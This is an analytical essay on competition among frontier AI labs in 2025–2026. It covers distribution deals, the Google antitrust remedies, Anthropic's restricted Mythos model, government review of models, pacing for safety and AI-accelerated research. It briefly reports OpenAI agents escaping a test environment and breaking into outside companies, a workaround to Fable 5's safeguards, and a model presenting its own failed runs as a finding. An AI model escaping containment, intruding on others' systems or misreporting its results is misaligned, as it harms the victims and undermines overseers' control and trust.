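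In 2022 Google paid Apple about $20 billion to be the default search engine in Safari. That payment is a share of advertising revenue that assistants don't yet earn, and it buys something different from Apple's payment for Google's frontier model. Even so, Google paid roughly twenty times as much for access to Apple's users as Apple was reported to be paying for access to the model.

The Siri agreement also gives Google less hold on customers than the search deal does. Siri users deal with Apple, and the software runs on Apple's devices and servers. Apple could later replace Gemini with another model, and most users might never notice. Google earns a fee and keeps a rival out of an important position for some years, but it doesn't gain Apple's customers.

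Meta can put an assistant in front of the more than 3.5 billion people who use Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp or its other apps every day. In May 2025 it reported a billion monthly users of Meta AI. Many of those users probably came across it in WhatsApp's search bar and asked it something in passing, so the figure is a better measure of Meta's reach than of how much people value the model.

### Office software and cloud platforms

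Microsoft's experience shows that a distribution channel can achieve little by itself. In January 2026 businesses had more than 450 million subscriptions to its office software, and 15 million of those included the paid version of its assistant, Copilot. After more than two years on sale, Copilot had reached about 3% of the customers who were easiest for Microsoft to sell to. Bundling gets people to try a product, but employers ask whether it is worth the money when they have to pay for it separately.

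Microsoft also weakened any one lab's hold on this channel. Copilot originally ran on OpenAI's models, and in September 2025 Microsoft began offering Anthropic's as well. Cloud platforms do the same on a larger scale, since they make it easy to buy one model and nearly as easy to buy a different one.

Google's position in the business market is hard to measure. It ranks a distant third in API spending, behind Anthropic and OpenAI, but Pejic argues that this leaves out much of the AI that businesses get as part of Google Workspace or Google Cloud. Use of Google's models through its own API also grew more than fourfold in a year, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute.

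OpenAI and Anthropic own no office suite or large cloud business, so they have looked for other ways to reach customers. Both are working with private equity firms to deploy their models in the companies those firms own. A private equity owner can have dozens of companies adopt the same supplier, so the lab doesn't have to persuade each one separately. *The Warring States Period* takes these partnerships as a sign that the labs don't expect API revenue to last.

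### Coding agents

Anthropic's strongest channel is its own product, Claude Code, which it released to the general public in May 2025. By February 2026, Claude Code's annualized revenue had passed $2.5 billion, over half of it from businesses. Programmers who use such a tool give it access to their company's code, write instructions about how their team works, and connect it to the systems that test and publish software. If they switched to another agent, they would have to redo this setup or at least check it.

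Programmers have still been willing to try competing coding agents. OpenAI's Codex more than tripled its weekly users in the first two months of 2026, to 1.6 million, while Claude Code was also growing fast. *The Warring States Period* credits Codex and the models behind it with reversing a general impression that OpenAI had lost its way.

Part of the reason is that customers can take much of their setup with them when they switch labs. Many coding agents read a team's instructions from a plain text file, and AGENTS.md, a common format for that file, came from OpenAI. Anthropic created the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to other software. The labs handed both standards to a foundation in December 2025. Each standard makes it easier for a lab to win customers from its rivals, but also to lose its own.

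A lab can also damage its own distribution channel. *The Warring States Period* lists several complaints about Anthropic in mid-2026. Claude Code had secretly transmitted users' time zones, mainly to detect distillation by Chinese labs. Anthropic had also started competing with its software partners, such as the design company Figma. A software company whose AI supplier becomes a competitor has good reason to look for another supplier.

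### Customers with several suppliers

Many customers add a second lab without leaving the first, contrary to the assumption behind the switching condition. When the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz surveyed 100 chief information officers in 2025, 37% of their companies used five or more models, up from 29% a year before. Some chose different models for different jobs. The survey also found that replacing the model behind an agent was getting harder, since a company may have tuned a long series of instructions to how one model behaves.

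Companies rarely switched AI suppliers. In a mid-2025 survey by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm that has invested in Anthropic, 11% of companies had changed supplier in the past year, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Yet Menlo estimates that market shares changed quickly. OpenAI's share of businesses' spending on model APIs fell from half in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. In 2026 Anthropic's share reached 55%, nearly double OpenAI's.

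Market growth reconciles these findings. For example, businesses might spend $100 million a year on models, with $50 million going to Alder. If the market grows to $400 million, and Alder keeps all its customers and their existing spending but wins only a fifth of the new spending, its revenue rises by $60 million to $110 million. Its market share still falls from 50% to 27.5%.

In a market growing this fast, locking in existing customers protects only a small part of next year's sales. Lock-in will become more valuable when growth slows, because a company with a better model will have fewer new customers to win.

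Companies also keep a second supplier as insurance. *The Warring States Period* predicts that June's interruption of access to Anthropic's best models will push customers toward systems that nobody can switch off at short notice. A company that has already connected a second model can move work to it in a day, so the next time a lab falls behind, its customers may react much faster than the survey figures suggest.

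### American limits on Google

Google's ability to use its channels depends partly on a court case about search. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained monopolies in search and search advertising through exclusive distribution agreements, which according to PPC Land were worth more than $26 billion a year. He announced his remedies in September 2025 and entered a final judgment on December 5. The remedies last six years and cover Gemini as well as search, because the court wanted to prevent Google from using the same tactics in AI.

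| Practice in the United States | Status under the judgment |
|---|---|
| Paying to make Google Search or Gemini the default | Allowed, for at most one year at a time |
| Paying on condition that the partner carries no rival | Forbidden |
| Paying for the placement of Search only if the partner also places Gemini | Forbidden |
| Licensing the Google Play app store only to phone makers that carry Gemini | Forbidden |
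| Owning Chrome and Android | Allowed |
| Keeping all search data from competitors | Forbidden |

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Court Endorses Behavioral Remedies, Rejects Structural Relief* explains how payment differs from exclusivity, and Mealey's *Judge Issues Judgment Outlining Injunctions In Antitrust Suits Against Google* (2025) covers the rule on Google Play. Under the last rule in the table, Google must give qualifying rivals some of its search index and data on how people use it, and must sell them search results and search ads.

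The one-year limit is probably the most important rule for the AI race. Samsung, for instance, can take Google's money to make Gemini the default, offer ChatGPT on the same phone, and reconsider the deal a year later. A default can therefore protect a weak model for about a year before a rival can try to outbid Google. But Google can usually afford to bid the most, because it already knows how to turn searches into advertising revenue.

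Critics think the judge was too lenient. Vaheesan (2026), in *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper*, complains that two courts have found Google broke the law but let it keep the tools it uses against competitors. In the other case, which concerned advertising technology, the judge also declined to break up the company. But Mehta said he might revisit a ban on payments if competition did not recover, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*.

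Both sides have appealed. In its filing, Google asks the court to overturn the original ruling and says that Apple and Mozilla chose its search engine because it was the best, according to MediaPost's *Google Petitions Appeals Court To Scrap Search Monopoly Verdict*. Google also asked Mehta to pause the requirements that it share data and sell results during the appeal, according to PPC Land (2026).

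The Justice Department and a group of states want stricter remedies. The states argue that without a ban on payments, Google will be "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct", according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9, 2026, so a decision is unlikely before 2027.

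If payments were banned, Google would lose its easiest way of buying a place on other companies' devices, but it would save billions of dollars a year, which it could spend on models. Apple would lose the income and have more reason to sell the position to an AI lab or fill it with its own product.

### European rules on Android and WhatsApp

The European Union relies more on general duties than on a single case. Its Digital Markets Act requires Google to give competitors free access to the same Android features that its own services use. For an assistant, those might include opening in response to a spoken phrase or acting inside other apps. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for rival AI services, how Google must share search data, and whether chatbot companies qualify to receive that data.

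Meta changed WhatsApp's business terms to bar other companies from offering general-purpose chatbots there from January 15, 2026, which left Meta AI as the only one. OpenAI said more than 50 million people had used ChatGPT on WhatsApp. In December 2025, Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the new terms, and in February the European Commission told Meta it intended to impose a similar order. Meta responded in March by offering to let rival chatbots back in across Europe for twelve months, for a fee.

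Paid access still leaves rivals at a disadvantage, because a chatbot company that pays Meta for each message has higher costs than Meta AI, which pays nothing. Still, losing WhatsApp doesn't seem to have hurt OpenAI much. The 50 million people who used ChatGPT there were about 6% of its weekly audience at the time, and many of them could install the app instead. That audience has grown by a third since February.

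### Whether a channel can carry a weaker model

The history of Internet Explorer suggests that a strong distribution channel can protect a poor product for years. Microsoft released version 6 in 2001 and took five years to replace it, while Firefox offered features that it lacked. Although users could switch browsers for free, Google's Chrome did not overtake Internet Explorer in worldwide use until 2012.

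Google provides a more recent test, because its models fell further behind the leading models between February and October 2026. Midway through those months, *The Warring States Period* observed that Google wasn't keeping up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's releases. Gemini's monthly users still rose from about 750 million at the end of 2025 to 950 million by the second quarter of 2026.

Growth then slowed to about 50 million in the third quarter, half the average of the previous two quarters. ChatGPT added about 200 million weekly users in the two months to early November. Google's weaker model may not explain the slowdown, because most people on free accounts never used its best one. Saturation among Android users would produce the same slowdown.

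Businesses react faster than casual users, especially when they buy coding tools. Programmers can see within days whether an agent finishes more of their work, and one failed project can cost more than a year's subscription. OpenAI lost nearly half its share of API spending in two years, which is a better guide to this market than the browser wars. A distribution channel might protect a lab for a year or more among casual users, but perhaps only for a few months among the customers who pay the most.

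### Paying for the race

Google's distribution channels already fund its frontier AI work. Its parent company, Alphabet, made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from businesses that predate chatbots. That profit was more than three times OpenAI's loss for the same quarter. Alphabet's shared AI research cost $7.7 billion, 71% more than a year earlier.

OpenAI is trying to make money from its audience in a similar way. In February 2026 it began testing ads in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. Evans also sees a strategic purpose in the ads, since they could pay for better models for free users, who might then use ChatGPT more.

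The possible income depends heavily on how much advertising earns per user. At $10 a year from each of ChatGPT's 1.1 billion free users, it would bring in $11 billion, about as much as OpenAI lost in the third quarter. Meta earned about $55 in advertising for each of its daily users in 2025. At that rate, ChatGPT's free users would bring in about $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's current revenue. OpenAI is unlikely to get near that soon, because most of its users don't visit every day and an answer has less room for ads than an endless feed of posts.

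Distribution channels do not give any company a lasting lead, because Google, Apple, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI each control a different one and none can shut the others out of all of them. Anthropic reached the highest revenue in the industry without a phone, a search engine or a social network. Distribution may even prolong the race by helping companies that fall behind stay in it. Google and Meta have both fallen behind, kept their users and paid for another attempt, whereas a company without other income could fail after a year with a poor model.

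A distribution channel could help more if it also made the model better. SpaceX tried this by buying Cursor, a popular coding tool, and using its data to train Grok 4.5. According to *The Warring States Period*, the result put SpaceX back in the race, though still short of the frontier. The gain didn't last beyond the autumn.

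## Keeping the strongest models private

A lab needs distribution only for the models it sells. It could keep its best model for itself, use it to make money in some other business, and sell the public a weaker one. Rivals can't distil the private model without access to its outputs, and they may not know how good it is.

### Using a model instead of selling it

Abramovitch thinks keeping their strongest models private is the most likely way for AI labs to become profitable. They can't cut research without falling behind, and they can't charge much more because customers switch easily and open models catch up within 6 to 12 months. But they could set up their own companies or form partnerships in industries where a better model gives an advantage over competitors.

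The main example is quantitative trading, in which firms use computer models to find slightly mispriced shares and other assets. Abramovitch puts the industry's net trading revenue at about $200 billion a year, with some firms making as much as $50 billion. Language models already help traders interpret press releases and earnings reports, and many people at AI labs used to work for trading firms.

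An advantage in trading is worth less when more firms have it. Suppose only Alder's model can tell from an earnings report that a $100 share is really worth $110. Alder can buy a lot of shares before the price catches up. If Birch's model can tell too, the two labs bid against each other and the price rises sooner, so the sellers keep more of the gain. Abramovitch assumes that the total value of an advantage falls in proportion to the number of firms that have it, and that those firms then split what is left:

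value to each firm = *V* / *n*²

Here *V* is what the advantage would be worth to a single firm, and *n* is the number of firms that have it. If *V* is $10 billion a year, two firms would make $5 billion between them, or $2.5 billion each. Five firms would make $2 billion in total. If Alder sold its model to five trading firms, it could therefore charge them at most $2 billion a year altogether, a fifth of what it could make by keeping the model and trading with it alone.

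Drug discovery is another candidate, and Anthropic has bought a company, Coefficient Bio, that could help it there. One reader of the essay objected by asking why shopping centres lease space to shops instead of running the shops themselves. Presumably shopkeepers know their trade better than the landlord does, and a lab's customers may likewise know theirs better than the lab. Another reader doubted that the people who run AI labs have the skills to manage a pharmaceutical company, and thought they would do better with software businesses, which they already understand.

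A third objection is that if open models are only a year behind, everyone will soon be able to do what the lab's own company does. This is a serious problem in trading, where an advantage disappears once competitors share it. It matters less for drugs, because a patent lasts 20 years from filing. A lab that found a promising molecule six months early could keep the rights to it long after rivals' models had caught up. However, clinical trials take years, so the income would arrive slowly, and most candidates fail.

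Trading is also too small to replace sales at the largest labs. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion a year, about a third of Abramovitch's figure for the whole trading industry. Most of that revenue depends on recent models, so a lab that kept its newest model private would lose customers unless its second-best could compete with its rivals' best. Using models privately for profit therefore suits a company that already has a large lead better than one trying to gain one.

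### Claude Mythos Preview

The best-known case of a lab holding back its strongest model had a different purpose. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic said in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners* that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting such flaws. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* notes that Anthropic published a 244-page model card, its first for a model it was not selling to the public.

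Anthropic instead offered the model to organisations that maintain important software, so they could fix flaws in that software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and says more than 40 other organisations got access. The price was $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage.

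By early June, the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, and Anthropic was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that finding flaws had become easier than checking, reporting and fixing them. Mantell and Stewart reported in July that 21 notable organisations had publicly disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. The timing suggests that Mythos caused the increase, though people were also using other models to look for flaws.

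Anthropic gave up some of the commercial advantages of secrecy. Google, a direct competitor, was one of the launch partners, and every other lab learned from the announcement that such a model was possible.

In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI seems to have got there sooner:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Weeks since the announcement |
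|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5, a public model of the same class | 9 |
| June 26 | OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 Sol, which sets a coding record in its tests | 11 |
| August 7 | OpenAI cannot rule out "Critical" hacking ability in its unreleased Astra model | 17 |
| September 1 | OpenAI concludes that Astra has reached that level | 21 |

The coding record comes from *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, and the August date from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a "Critical" model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI did not compare Astra directly with Mythos Preview, so four to five months is only a rough estimate of Anthropic's lead in this area. Anthropic had presumably finished Mythos Preview some time before announcing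 it.

OpenAI also competed by being less restrictive. Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense* reports that OpenAI opened a security-focused model to thousands of developers while Anthropic was limiting Mythos to a few companies.

Anthropic ended most of the restriction itself after nine weeks. On June 2 it wrote that it had not developed safeguards strong enough for a general release and that, to its knowledge, no one else had either. A week later it released Fable 5, which uses the same underlying model as the restricted Mythos 5 but blocks risky security requests. The company still sells its best model in two versions. On a test of scientific research, the public Fable 5.2 scores 74.6% and the restricted Mythos 5.2 scores 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Rivals can therefore try to distil most of the restricted model's abilities from the public one. The price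 of Mythos has also fallen from $25 to $8 per million input tokens.

### What public rankings miss

Labs can have much better models than the ones they sell. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. That was enough for a gold medal, but OpenAI said it didn't plan to release a model with that level of mathematical ability for several months. In the meantime, rankings of public models didn't reflect that ability.

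The rankings can therefore hide one company's lead as well as understate every company's abilities. Suppose Alder and Birch both sell models that score 170 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Alder's unreleased model would score 180 and Birch's would score 172. The public sees a tie, but Alder is about five months ahead at this year's pace. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI and Anthropic are in this position.

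### How a government can cut a lead short

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that invites developers to let the government examine their most advanced models before release. The White House first proposed a 90-day review but cut it to 30 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity* explains that agencies use classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models the order's framework covers. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

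Ten days later, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, an export-control directive barring all foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even inside the United States. The models had been out for three days. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Keeping a model private would therefore not protect a lab from such an order, which could bar many of its researchers from using the model.

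The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed nothing dangerous, because weaker models such as GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the method over 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) reports that on June 26 the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

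The interruption lasted 19 days, a large part of the roughly seven weeks that a top model typically keeps its lead. But it did little lasting harm to Anthropic's sales, which kept growing fast in the third quarter.

OpenAI faced a milder version of the same treatment. It had planned an open launch for GPT-5.6, but at the government's request it began on June 26 with about 20 government-approved companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) quotes the company's objection that such a process should not become "the long-term default". The Commerce Department cleared a wider release on July 8, according to Stan's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (2026).

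A review that delays every lab equally leaves the gaps between them unchanged. Suppose Alder finishes a model on June 1 and Birch finishes an equally good one on July 13. If both wait 30 days, Alder still has a 42-day head start. If only Alder waits, its head start shrinks to 12 days. American reviews don't delay the release of Chinese models in China, so they could help Chinese labs catch up.

The government's discretion may therefore matter more than the length of the review. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that a president could hold back one company's model while letting a competitor release its own. The think tank is a critic of the administration, but the Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to let it use Claude for surveillance or autonomous warfare. The administration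 reportedly finished its framework in early August without publishing it. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) said outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covers.

### Would a leader slow down?

Some people hope that a company with a secure lead would use it to develop AI more carefully. Without a lead, the labs face what Axios calls a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer to slow down together. With made-up payoffs, Alder's first in each pair, it looks like this:

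| | Birch slows | Birch races |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder slows** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Alder races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A long lead lets Alder be cautious without falling behind Birch. If Alder is a year ahead, it can slow down for three months while Birch races and still have the better model.

Anthropic's safety policy reflects this reasoning. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026, Anthropic promises to delay development if it believes both that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. That promise probably doesn't require much of Anthropic while it is level with OpenAI. OpenAI's equivalent, the Preparedness Framework, requires stronger safeguards for a model with Critical abilities, even during development. But the 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection.

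OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026 even though it had no clear lead. In July its agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until August 28. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays" to the company's research. OpenAI's new monitoring also uses extra computing power equal to about 20% of the inference it covers.

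Despite the delay, OpenAI's Astra led Epoch AI's index when it came out in September. That suggests a lab can pause for a few weeks without falling behind, even in a close race. It is weaker evidence about longer pauses, or about what a lab would do without an embarrassing incident to respond to. Siegler also mentions more cynical explanations for the labs' caution, such as wanting to control spending before going public or a shortage of computing power.

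Many of the labs' employees don't expect any company to slow down for long by itself. On July 28, 1,224 of them published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. They aren't asking anyone to slow down yet. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement and that Amodei signed it. One count it cites suggests that roughly 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google, though the staff totals come from LinkedIn.

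Companies may need the government's help for legal reasons too. One signer, an OpenAI employee, pointed out that an agreement between competitors to slow down raises antitrust problems.

Leads in this race are usually too short for a lab to slow down much for safety unless its rivals do too. A lab seven weeks ahead could pause for two weeks and stay in front, but a twelve-week safety investigation would leave it five weeks behind. Mowshowitz expects companies to make some sacrifices for safety but seldom to "burn the lead" completely.

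However, short delays may be worth more than they used to be. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who once thought pausing was pointless, since a year's delay after GPT-2 would have changed nothing. The commenter now thinks six months could be decisive, because AI agents have made the best safety researchers much faster. Chinese labs trail American ones by roughly six months, so if the American labs slowed down together, they would have about that long before Chinese models caught up. They might have longer if they kept their newest models private so that nobody could distil them.

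## AI that speeds up AI research

A lab can keep its best model private and use it to help develop the next one. If the next model arrives sooner and is better at research, recursive self-improvement has begun. The mathematician Jack Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" for a runaway version of this process in 1965 (Chow, 2026, *China races against US for AI's holy grail*).

Companies use the newer term loosely. ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026) reports that some apply it to any help AI gives in improving models, and others only to AI that does so without people. The loop has existed in the first sense for years, because researchers have used one generation of models to write code for the next. A lab would need a much stronger form of the loop to get away from its rivals.

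### How the loop works

Most research at a frontier lab repeats a cycle like this:

1. A researcher proposes a change, such as a new mix of training data.
2. Someone writes the code to test it.
3. The lab trains small models with and without the change.
4. A researcher reads the results and decides whether to drop the idea, alter it or test it on a larger model.
5. The changes that survive go into the next big training run, and the resulting model helps with the next cycle.

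AI already does much of the coding in AI research. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, with six for writing code, three for waiting on experiments and one for deciding what to do. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the project takes 4.6 weeks, so research goes a little more than twice as fast. Even instant coding would leave four weeks. To go much faster, a lab needs AI that can also make good decisions or learn as much from fewer, smaller experiments.

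### Why one company might win

*The Warring States Period* expects the lead to keep passing between labs unless one achieves a decisive breakthrough in self-improvement, which could make the race winner-take-most. Even then, a government could nationalise the winning lab if its models became too powerful. The essay's working assumption for investors is that no such breakthrough will come within the next few years.

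An efficient training method gives a lab one advantage, which shrinks as rivals copy the method. A model that speeds up research could keep producing new improvements while rivals are still copying the old ones.

A simple model shows how strong this effect has to be. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let *L* be Alder's lead over Birch, measured in months of progress at the pace before AI began to help, and let *d* be the share of the lead that Birch removes each month by copying:

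change in *L* per month = (Alder's speed − Birch's speed) − *d* × *L*

Suppose Alder makes 2.0 months of progress per month, Birch makes 1.6, and *d* is 0.1. When Alder is one month ahead, it gains 0.4 months and loses 0.1 each month, so its lead grows. When it is four months ahead, it gains 0.4 and loses 0.4, so its lead stops growing even if Alder stays faster. Birch can make those four months of progress in only two and a half calendar months.

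Suppose Alder's speed advantage comes from its lead, because a better model speeds up research more. The speed gap becomes *k* × *L*, and the lead changes by (*k* − *d*) × *L* each month. With *k* at 0.15, a two-month lead grows by 5% a month and doubles in about 14 months. With *k* at 0.05, it shrinks by 5% a month and halves in about the same time. The lead grows without limit only when *k* is larger than *d*. Because Birch has AI too, how much AI speeds up research in general doesn't determine whether *k* is larger than *d*.

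### What models can do on research tasks

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests frontier models, tracks how long a task they can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

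The best time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who tried the same tasks.

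A computer can check the answers to these tasks, so they are a good guide to how well models code but a poor one to how well they choose research ideas. METR therefore added some tasks that need judgment. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on hard-to-score work too, but labs can't easily use reinforcement learning on a task if nobody can quickly tell whether an answer is good.

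Epoch AI found a similar pattern when it looked for faster progress across several measures. Progress had sped up on three, which were mostly about programming and mathematics. Epoch AI found no speedup on a fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models attempt without outside tools, but it had too little early data to rule one out.

### The labs' own figures

The numbers that describe AI's contribution at Anthropic differ by a factor of six, mainly because they measure different things:

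| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Code merged per day, second quarter of 2026 compared with 2021–2024 | 8 times |
| Staff members' informal estimates of their own speed-up | 12 times |
| Overall pace of model improvement, by METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |

Research productivity need not rise as much as code output. Kwa (2026), who works at METR, put the eightfold increase in code into several standard economic models and concluded that coding agents alone had made Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old code, which is doubtful when AI writes it. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

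People also tend to notice time saved more than value gained. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents typically said AI tools made them three times as fast but raised the value of their work only 1.4 to 2 times. They estimated that the tools had raised this value 1.3 times as of March 2025 and 2 times as of March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. METR warns that even these answers may be too high.

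In September Anthropic said Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development. "Leading" means Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish this share along with figures on how they oversee AI agents and divide their compute. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, extrapolated from Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

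OpenAI announced the same month that it had built an automated "research intern", a system able to do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Both companies warn about self-improving AI while working to build it. *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race* (Perrigo, 2026) also describes this tension. Elon Musk said in March that people were gradually dropping out of the process of developing Grok. So at least three American competitors are trying to automate their research, although only Anthropic has let outsiders examine the effect closely.

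### Has Anthropic doubled its speed?

From August 12 to October 29, METR studied Anthropic from the inside with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and saw internal data on test scores, computing and staffing. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results.

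METR measured Anthropic's progress using the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which includes unreleased models. Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had probably mattered in late 2025.

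*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the public models alone could suggest a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9 times. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Catching up could also explain the difference. OpenAI led the public index for most of 2025 and Anthropic drew level in 2026, so Anthropic had to improve faster than the frontier for a while. The frontier rose by about 20 points in the past year, about 1.3 times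 its longer-run average of 15.5.

The evidence behind the 80% figure is mostly secret, so the public can check the rise in scores more easily than its cause. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions, and says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

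Anthropic's statements moved in the same direction as METR's. In an August document, the company said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), METR later calculated from the private version of the document that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. Anthropic's safety policy sets the warning threshold at a factor of two, provided AI is plausibly the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models had already crossed the threshold in July. In its prospectus, Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

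### A test on real research work

Epoch AI tests AI models on its staff's work, which is a useful check on whether AI can take over research. The October round covered tasks such as planning research projects and designing graphics. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. A supervisor would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back.

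One failure is particularly relevant to the loop. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. An automated researcher that made this mistake a thousand times overnight would leave its lab with as many false results to sort out.

Fable 5.2 scored much higher in November, but Hong found that the models still reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempt and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also preferred their own work to better work by people, which would be a serious flaw in a system that has to judge its own experiments. However, two Claude models analysed a data center as well as a contractor would have, and Epoch AI has handed its basic chart-making over to AI.

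Epoch AI's results are compatible with METR's, because a lab can get a large speed-up from AI that does the coding while people choose the experiments and catch mistakes like Astra's. Epoch AI's staff also write reports about AI rather than train frontier models, so their work is only partly similar to a frontier lab's. But the results suggest that using AI to speed up AI research still depends on human researchers, whose numbers grow slowly and who can change employers.

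### Do ideas run out?

Even if AI did all the AI research, progress might not keep accelerating, because each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, 2025) examines this for the case where the number of chips stays fixed and only the software improves.

Their answer depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient does it twice as fast. The next doubling of efficiency then takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much work, at twice the speed. If the first doubling takes a year, the following ones take this long:

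| *r* | First doubling | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 12 months | 16 months | 22 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.7 months | 9.5 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months |

Progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below. To estimate *r*, Eth and Davidson compared how fast software had improved in several areas of AI with how fast research effort had grown. They thought *r* was probably above 1 but were very uncertain.

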